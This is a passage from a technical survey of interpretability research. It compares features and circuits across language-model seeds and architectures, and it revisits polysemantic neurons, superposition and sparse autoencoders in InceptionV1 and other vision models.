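Adam favours the residual stream's own axes, but most of the stream can still be randomly oriented while a few coordinates stay aligned with those axes. Adam's outliers occupy only a few coordinates, so they would barely affect a distance computed over all 512 axes. If five outlier axes in one model mapped exactly onto five in another, the distance would fall by only about 0.15. A random rotation should give an average distance of about 29.8 or slightly more, so the measured 29.6 is compatible with a few shared axes. Procrustes alignment also subtracts the average activation vector, which removes much of any coordinate that is large regardless of the input.

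### Moving vectors between models

McCann took steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia seed and added them unchanged to models trained from other seeds. The vectors disturbed these models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original model's. This is good evidence against reusing vectors without aligning them, but it doesn't show that rotating them first would make them work. McCann still lists that as a prediction in a later summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

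Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a more flexible map in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They learned affine maps, which combine a matrix with an offset, between models of different sizes within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. Probes and steering vectors transferred well. Using a small model's autoencoder as the starting point for a larger model's also reduced the training needed by up to half.

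Rotations can also leave large errors. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used rotations to align language models trained separately on different languages. In the eighth layer, the remaining error was 79% to 93% as large as the activations. This error had little effect on retrieval, which looks for the matching item in the other model. Neither an affine map nor a small neural network did better. Most of the error lay outside the 50 directions with the highest variance, but a model may rely on directions with little variance. A rotation accurate enough for retrieval may therefore be too inaccurate for transferring a whole dictionary.

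### Same behaviour, different division of labour

The bracket models also show that two seeds can produce nearly identical outputs with different circuits. McCann removed each of the eight attention heads and two MLPs in turn and measured the damage. After alignment, the damage in one seed correlated with the damage in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though these seeds shared their input and output weights.

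Ten components are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to infer shared circuits from shared behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that also found several algorithms for the same task in small networks.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

MLP neurons are easier to compare across seeds, because the nonlinearity fixes their axes in everything but their order.

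Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds. For every neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and averaged the difference over the four other models. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5.

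Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 passed (about 1.3%). The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. Most universal neurons responded to something clear, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. They also fired rarely and strongly, whereas the activations of other neurons looked roughly normally distributed.

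The share of neurons that count as universal depends on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small at several points in training in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. At the latest point, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. They also found that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others, about 94% of the neurons, changed them very little. The second result is surprising and needs replication.

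These low shares are a problem for anyone who hopes to reuse one model's neuron labels on another. They are weaker evidence against using neurons as the basis for interpreting a single model. A neuron can have a clear meaning without a counterpart in another model, and one-to-one matching misses any feature represented by one neuron in one seed but split between two in another. The models are also much older and smaller than those in which Goodfire found mostly interpretable neurons.

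### Related transformers

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares the arrangement of latents instead of their directions, because models of different widths have no common set of axes. The study paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most with its own, then tested whether the paired decoder directions had a similar geometry, using measures that a rotation doesn't affect. McCann lists this study among those that rely on direct decoder similarity, but its measures don't require the models to share axes.

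SVCCA measures how well a linear map can match the main directions in the two sets of latents. RSA measures whether latents that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and almost zero for random pairings.

An exact rotation would preserve every distance and give an RSA score of 1, so the two sets of latents are far from being rotated copies. SVCCA also allows stretching, so a high SVCCA score is easier to reach.

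Similarity was higher for some groups of related latents. In two Pythia models, latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. The score for country latents in two Gemma models did not differ significantly from the score for shuffled pairs.

Lan and colleagues filtered out pairs of latents that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and latents that shared a partner. The main comparisons kept only 10% to 30% of the pairs, and the filtering raised the scores. The results therefore show that a minority of latents have a similar arrangement in both models. The main comparisons don't test a change of architecture, because all the models were transformers and each comparison was within one family, such as Llama 3 with Llama 3.1.

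### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba is a language model without attention. Each layer carries a fixed-size state from token to token, and a short convolution mixes information from the last few tokens before it enters the state. Wang and colleagues compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model to a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer that had the same tokenizer and training data.

One study compared Pythia and Mamba by training an autoencoder with 24,576 latents after every block of each model. For each Pythia latent, it found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 when the comparison was with a Pythia model trained from a second seed, and 0.81 when it was with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore seems to have lowered the correlation only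 slightly more than changing the seed did. Comparing neurons directly showed almost no similarity. A third architecture, RWKV, gave slightly lower correlations than Mamba.

The comparison may overstate Mamba's similarity to Pythia for two reasons. Mamba has 24 blocks and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia latent had twice as many possible matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia seed. The best matches were also mostly latents for single tokens, which autoencoders find even in random networks. More complex latents usually had correlations of 0.3 to 0.8, partly because two latents with the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples. The study is good evidence that the two architectures represent many of the same simple features, but it doesn't test whether their vectors are interchangeable.

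Wang and colleagues also compared a circuit. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, language models tend to predict B. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to B's position. When A reappears, a second head uses that information to find B and copy it.

To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers replaced parts of its computation with values from a text that had a different token in place of B. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points, while replacing the state in any other layer didn't lower it by much more than 2. The information entered layer 17's state one token late. Replacing the state's input at A or B had no effect, but replacing it at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. By that token, the convolution had combined A and B. The same delay appeared in a task about people's names,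 and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain it.

The two models use the same general algorithm, but its steps happen in different places. A researcher who expected Mamba to follow the transformer circuit would look for B entering Mamba's state at B's own position and would not find it there.

### A 99.98% match

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger result. They compared the same size of Mamba with a 70-million-parameter Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's latents align with a latent in Pythia.

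Nagaraj and colleagues used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. They counted a latent as aligned if its best score was above 0.35, a threshold they chose after looking at the results. Every score was between 0.23 and 0.41. If two latents fire equally often, a score of 0.41 means that only 58% of each one's firings coincide with the other's. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no scores for random pairs, so the 99.98% figure is very weak evidence of shared features.

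The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 latents for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba latent more possible matches. The size difference also matters for the study's other main claim. One Mamba latent responded to web addresses, hyphens and capital letters, while its Pythia partner responded only to times in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine features, but the smaller dictionary could also have merged unrelated features.

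### Autoencoders for recurrent state

Some recurrent models store information in a state matrix, and a standard autoencoder can't edit individual writes to it. In the simplest case, each token writes to the state by adding a rank-one matrix kvᵀ. When a later token reads the state with a query q, this write contributes (k · q)v, so the query retrieves v if it matches k.

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained autoencoders whose dictionary entries have the same form as these writes. To test an entry, Young replaced one of the model's own writes with it, then compared the resulting predictions with those made when the write was deleted. A useful replacement should change the model's original predictions less than deletion does.

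| Model | Replacement did better than deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 48% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 45.3% |

The method worked on two quite different architectures but did no better than chance on a larger Qwen model, so scale or the choice of layer may matter as much as architecture. Young also derived a formula for how an added write changes a token's score. The formula was very accurate on the small Qwen model but failed on Mamba-2, where using it to steer the model's text also had no effect.

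Each model needed its own dictionary, so these experiments transferred the method but not the directions. The directions weren't stable even within one model. When Young retrained the autoencoder from another seed, fewer than 1% of the dictionary entries had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training a single one on several models. A crosscoder does this by giving each latent its own direction in every model. In the version that *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, the activation vectors a and b of two models on the same token produce one list of latents:

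z = ReLU(W_A a + W_B b + c)

Two decoders then rebuild both vectors from that list:

a′ = D_A z + c_A

b′ = D_B z + c_B

A crosscoder can compare models of different widths without finding a rotation between them. A latent with a substantial direction in both decoders represents something the models share, while a latent whose direction is close to zero in one decoder belongs mainly to the other model. *SPARC* (2025) applies a shared dictionary to different types of data as well as different models, and Young cites 2026 work that extends crosscoders across architectures.

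Joint training can also exaggerate what the models have in common. Suppose one model has a latent for dogs and the other has one for pets. Merging latents that are active together reduces the sparsity penalty, so the crosscoder may learn a single latent for both models, even though this adds a small reconstruction error. Even a correctly shared latent shows only that two directions are active on the same texts. Researchers still have to change each direction in its own model to find out whether the two models use them in the same way.

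## From small image classifiers to large models

Researchers first tried many of their methods on small image classifiers, which are easier to interpret. Moving from an image classifier to a language model changes the task, input, architecture and size at once.

### Why small classifiers are easier

An MNIST classifier has only ten outputs, so a hidden layer of 100 neurons can give each output its own direction, at right angles to the others, and have 90 dimensions left over. Llama 3.1 8B computes scores for about 128,000 tokens from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens can't all be at right angles to each other.

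Small classifiers also depend on features that occur often. In the two-feature example from Shi and colleagues, representing both features with one number produces 2p times the error of dropping one feature, where p is how often each feature occurs. This ratio is a fifth at p = 0.1, which is roughly how often each digit appears in MNIST. It is two millionths for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, such as the name of a minor politician. Training on text should therefore favour superposition much more strongly.

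The input matters too, because Baker began the search for sparse Jacobians at the pixels, which already have fixed meanings, whereas the entries of a language model's token vectors don't. Baker's classifier also had no skip connections, which constrain how layers can be rotated relative to each other.

Success on a digit classifier is therefore weak evidence about language models, while failure should be more informative because the conditions were easy. But a failure can also come from a flaw in one particular network. Cammarata argues that this happened with InceptionV1, which looked tangled and helped persuade much of the field to stop studying neurons directly.

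### How InceptionV1 became the standard example

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, dates from 2014 and has about 7 million weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) were surprised by how much of it they could understand. They found that curve detectors combined into a circle detector, and that wheel and window detectors combined into a car detector. Many neurons in the early layers belonged to families that detect the same thing at different angles or in different colours, and similar families appeared in other image models.

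Neurons in later layers were harder to interpret. For example, neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer before the output, the researchers found almost no easily interpretable neurons.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the discussion of polysemantic neurons back to neuroscience in the 1960s and to Geoffrey Hinton's work on artificial networks in the early 1980s. *Zoom In* described a circuit that seemed to explain them. One layer of InceptionV1 had a clear car detector, but in the next layer the car signal spread over neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it.

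Suppose a car adds 1 to the activation of each of ten dog neurons, while any one dog adds 1 to at most two of them. A later neuron that sums all ten would receive 10 from a car and at most 2 from a dog, so a threshold of 5 would distinguish cars from dogs. If this explanation is right, some later neuron should respond to the combination.

Cammarata now writes that this was the only such circuit the researchers showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. One example is weak evidence for a general theory, although the toy models of 2022 later gave superposition separate support.

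### The two famous examples, revisited

Early researchers often studied a neuron by synthesising an image, starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), the technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports Cammarata's explanation that this misled them because the network's training data contained many cats and dogs. The search often drifted towards whiskers and fur even when the neuron detected something more general. Cammarata's team constrained the search to follow activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what pushes each neuron strongly in the negative direction.

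With these tools, they concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and a fireboat's water jets activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. The flames and water jets are the most persuasive examples, because a neuron that merely combined cats with cars should not respond to them. To confirm the description, researchers would also need to know how often V shapes fail to activate the neuron, and whether a cat's face activates it more strongly than an equally sharp V on another object.

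For the second example, AI agents traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons turned out to detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Their signal then feeds later circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata found nothing that decodes the combination of dog neurons as a hidden car.

This is the stronger of the two reanalyses because it tests a specific prediction of the superposition account. A later car neuron can still use "facing the camera" as one of several clues, but that is ordinary composition. The result removes a famous piece of evidence for superposition, though superposition may still occur elsewhere, including in other parts of InceptionV1.

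### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1. He reports that, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every scale. In smaller networks a single neuron might respond to all cars, while larger networks have separate neurons for different kinds of car.

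He attributes the improvement to ordinary architectural changes introduced to help deep layers learn. Leiphone gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern design whose last layer is over 99% legible. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 with skip connections, layer normalisation and a wide hidden layer in each block, much like a transformer's MLP. InceptionV1 has no skip connections, and modern designs differ from it in several other ways, so the result doesn't show which change matters most.

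The jump from almost none to almost all also involved both better networks and better tools. Leiphone reports that the new tools alone made the original InceptionV1 considerably easier to interpret. But Cammarata finds that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the change in architecture probably explains part of the improvement.

The 99% figure rests on people's judgement of what activates and suppresses each neuron, which is hard to calibrate. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that the images that most activate a direction can look coherent even when the direction is random, and constraining the synthesised images to resemble real activations might make any direction look more sensible. A good check would be to apply the same procedure to a randomly rotated copy of the last layer and have raters judge both versions without knowing which is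 which. Cammarata has put the retrained network online, so outsiders can at least inspect its neurons.

No group outside Goodfire appears to have replicated the retraining. Newsroomamerica.com (October 2026) reports objections to the essay's broader argument, such as Chris Potts's view that the essay is little more than a hunch, but none based on tests of the networks.

Even if the figure is correct, the last layer of an image classifier is a favourable place to look. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there and 1,000 output classes, so each neuron could stand for roughly one class. If the 300-fold range of sizes refers to the number of weights, it is only about a 17-fold range in width, because the number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths. Llama 3.1 8B has over 1,000 times as many weights as InceptionV1.

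### Squeezing 480 neurons into ten

Cammarata tested what happens when a layer has very few neurons by cutting layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retraining the network from scratch. The network had no skip connections, so no information could bypass the layer. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were interpretable but responded to a broader range of features than before. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected circles.

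Cammarata takes this as evidence against superposition, which would predict a mix of unrelated features. But the compression to ten dimensions may have been too severe for superposition to work at all. If the original layer had 480 features, each active at just 2% of positions in an image, about ten would be active at a typical position, as many as there are dimensions. Superposition works only when far fewer features are active than there are dimensions. Otherwise the features interfere too much, as they did in the toy models when features were common.

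Compressing the layer less, and choosing one with rarer features, would be a better test. The experiment still shows that a network with very little capacity can merge related features into sensible broader ones. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in their toy models, where features that tended to occur together could end up sharing one direction when the model lacked the capacity to represent both.

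### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Sparse autoencoders are another way to study the original network. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton (2024) trained them on five early layers, with two to eight times as many latents as neurons. The autoencoder for layer 3b, for example, had 3,840 latents for the layer's 480 neurons.

The known curve detectors in InceptionV1 left gaps at some angles. Gorton found latents that filled these gaps and others that separated the functions of some polysemantic neurons. She also found that neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features.

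The missing detectors have two possible explanations. The network may represent curves at those angles along directions that combine several neurons, so looking at one neuron at a time would miss them. Or it may represent angle as a continuous quantity. A curve halfway between two detectors' preferred angles would activate both weakly, and a large dictionary could give that combination its own latent. The new latents would then be accurate but somewhat arbitrary, like seven latents for positions on a circle. This explanation accounts less well for the contributions from neurons outside the known curve family.

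In a preliminary study, Gorton also reported interpretable features and circuits in the last layer. If that result holds, the original last layer did contain interpretable directions, but they were not apparent from its individual neurons. The retrained networks would then differ from the original mainly in how well those directions line up with the neurons.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends this work to more of the network. Each InceptionV1 block applies filters of different sizes in parallel branches, and the paper gives examples of related features clustering in a single branch. It also describes features spread across more than one layer, which is called cross-layer superposition. Researchers who examine one layer's neurons at a time could misinterpret such features.

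Cammarata disputes the value of these dictionaries. According to Leiphone, he found that autoencoder latents responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and he suspects that many of the supposedly untangled features are artefacts. Gorton's curve detectors are a reasonable counterexample, because they respond to a specific range of angles. The two findings may also concern different layers or dictionaries. How broadly or neatly latents and neurons respond can't show which of them better describes what the network uses, so researchers would need to change both and compare the effects on the output.

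### People tested the units of larger vision models

The best controlled evidence from vision models points against Cammarata's belief that better-performing models are generally easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understood 767 units from nine models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly.

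None of the nine models had units that were easier to interpret than InceptionV1's. Increasing the size of the model or dataset didn't help, and neither did changing the architecture or training method. The models included a ConvNeXt, the kind of network that Leiphone singles out as interpretable.

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, the example images will show both, and a participant can correctly pick a new picture of either. So the human test measures whether people can predict a unit's strong activations, not whether the unit has a single meaning. The original InceptionV1 may have scored well despite having polysemantic neurons. The test also used units from throughout each network, whereas Cammarata's most striking figure is for the last layer.

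A 2024 follow-up study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, is harder to reconcile with his view. It scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models with an automated measure that agreed well with human results. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, and interpretability also tended to fall as accuracy rose during training.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes features lie along individual units. A low score could therefore mean that a model's features are hard to understand or that they lie along other directions. Still, because the team applied the same test to every model, their comparison across architectures is more reliable than one based on separate inspections. Running the test on Cammarata's retrained networks would be an obvious next step.

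### Residual networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers are a useful intermediate case because they process images but have a residual stream. In 2025, Sonia Joseph and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image transformer and tested how precisely they could steer the model's output. About 10% to 15% of both neurons and autoencoder latents were steerable, so the autoencoders provided thousands more steerable directions only because they had more latents.

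Joseph and colleagues also found that effective autoencoders for vision can have many more active latents than those for language, which fits the idea that visual features are less sparse than text features. A number of active latents that works well for one kind of model may therefore work poorly for the other.

Mateusz Pach and colleagues reported in the same year that autoencoder latents in CLIP were much more monosemantic than the coordinates of the layers they came from. The comparison used residual stream coordinates rather than MLP neurons, so it may make neurons look worse than they are, as the MLP-output baseline did in language models.

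Dictionaries are also unstable in vision models. Thomas Fel and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on similar data from the same vision model could learn sharply different directions. They saw this problem in both residual networks and vision transformers, and reduced it by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which limits how far the directions can be from the data.

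### What carried over

A method can run on a large model even if that model lacks the structure the method found in a small one, as happened with the Local Interaction Basis. A method's weaknesses can also carry over, and some must for mathematical reasons. For example, a rotation cannot add axes, whatever the size of the model.

| Method | Result on small models | What happened at larger scale | What carried over |
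|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations for sparse Jacobians | Sparser middle layer in an MNIST classifier | Skip connections require a shared rotation, and a simple version faded with depth in CLIP and GPT-J | Little so far |
| Local Interaction Basis | Sparser connections than PCA on CIFAR-10 | Mostly uninterpretable directions in GPT-2 small | The method, but not the finding |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | Recognisable strokes in MNIST classifiers | A few eigenvectors still dominated in small language models, but autoencoders had to supply the outputs to study | Part of the finding |
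| Parameter decomposition | Recovered known parts of toy networks | Split a 67-million-parameter language model into 9,972 pieces, with weak robustness | The method, after redesign |
| Sparse autoencoders | Interpretable latents in a one-layer transformer | Worked on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but latents still split and varied between seeds | The method and its weaknesses |
| Native neurons | 99% to 100% legible in the last layer of retrained InceptionV1 | About 90% of poles had one main job in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B | Much of the finding, by Goodfire's measures |

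Sparse autoencoders have transferred better than the other methods. Scaling them to large models required changes to the training procedure, but the basic design of an encoder, a sparse list and a decoder stayed the same. Split latents and unstable dictionaries have also persisted, so anyone who trains an autoencoder on a new architecture should expect both problems until tests show otherwise.

A toy model can mislead even when a method succeeds on it, as happened with parameter decomposition. One of the test networks for attribution-based parameter decomposition seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines that network and finds that its noisy residual stream mixed the inputs, which unintentionally changed the answers the network learned to give.

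To test whether this mattered, the study separated the intended ReLU task from the mixing. The network's advantage over one that handled only 50 functions grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. The decomposition may still describe the trained network correctly, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that the method can handle computation in superposition. Larger toy models of the same design would have had the same flaw.

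The results on native neurons are the best candidate for carrying over from image classifiers to language models. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that neurons in a language model rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, which gives these results some support from outside Goodfire. But the language-model evidence is less clear-cut than the figures for InceptionV1. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic", and inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rises with model size, a problem that a classifier with 1,024 neurons in its last layer doesn't have.
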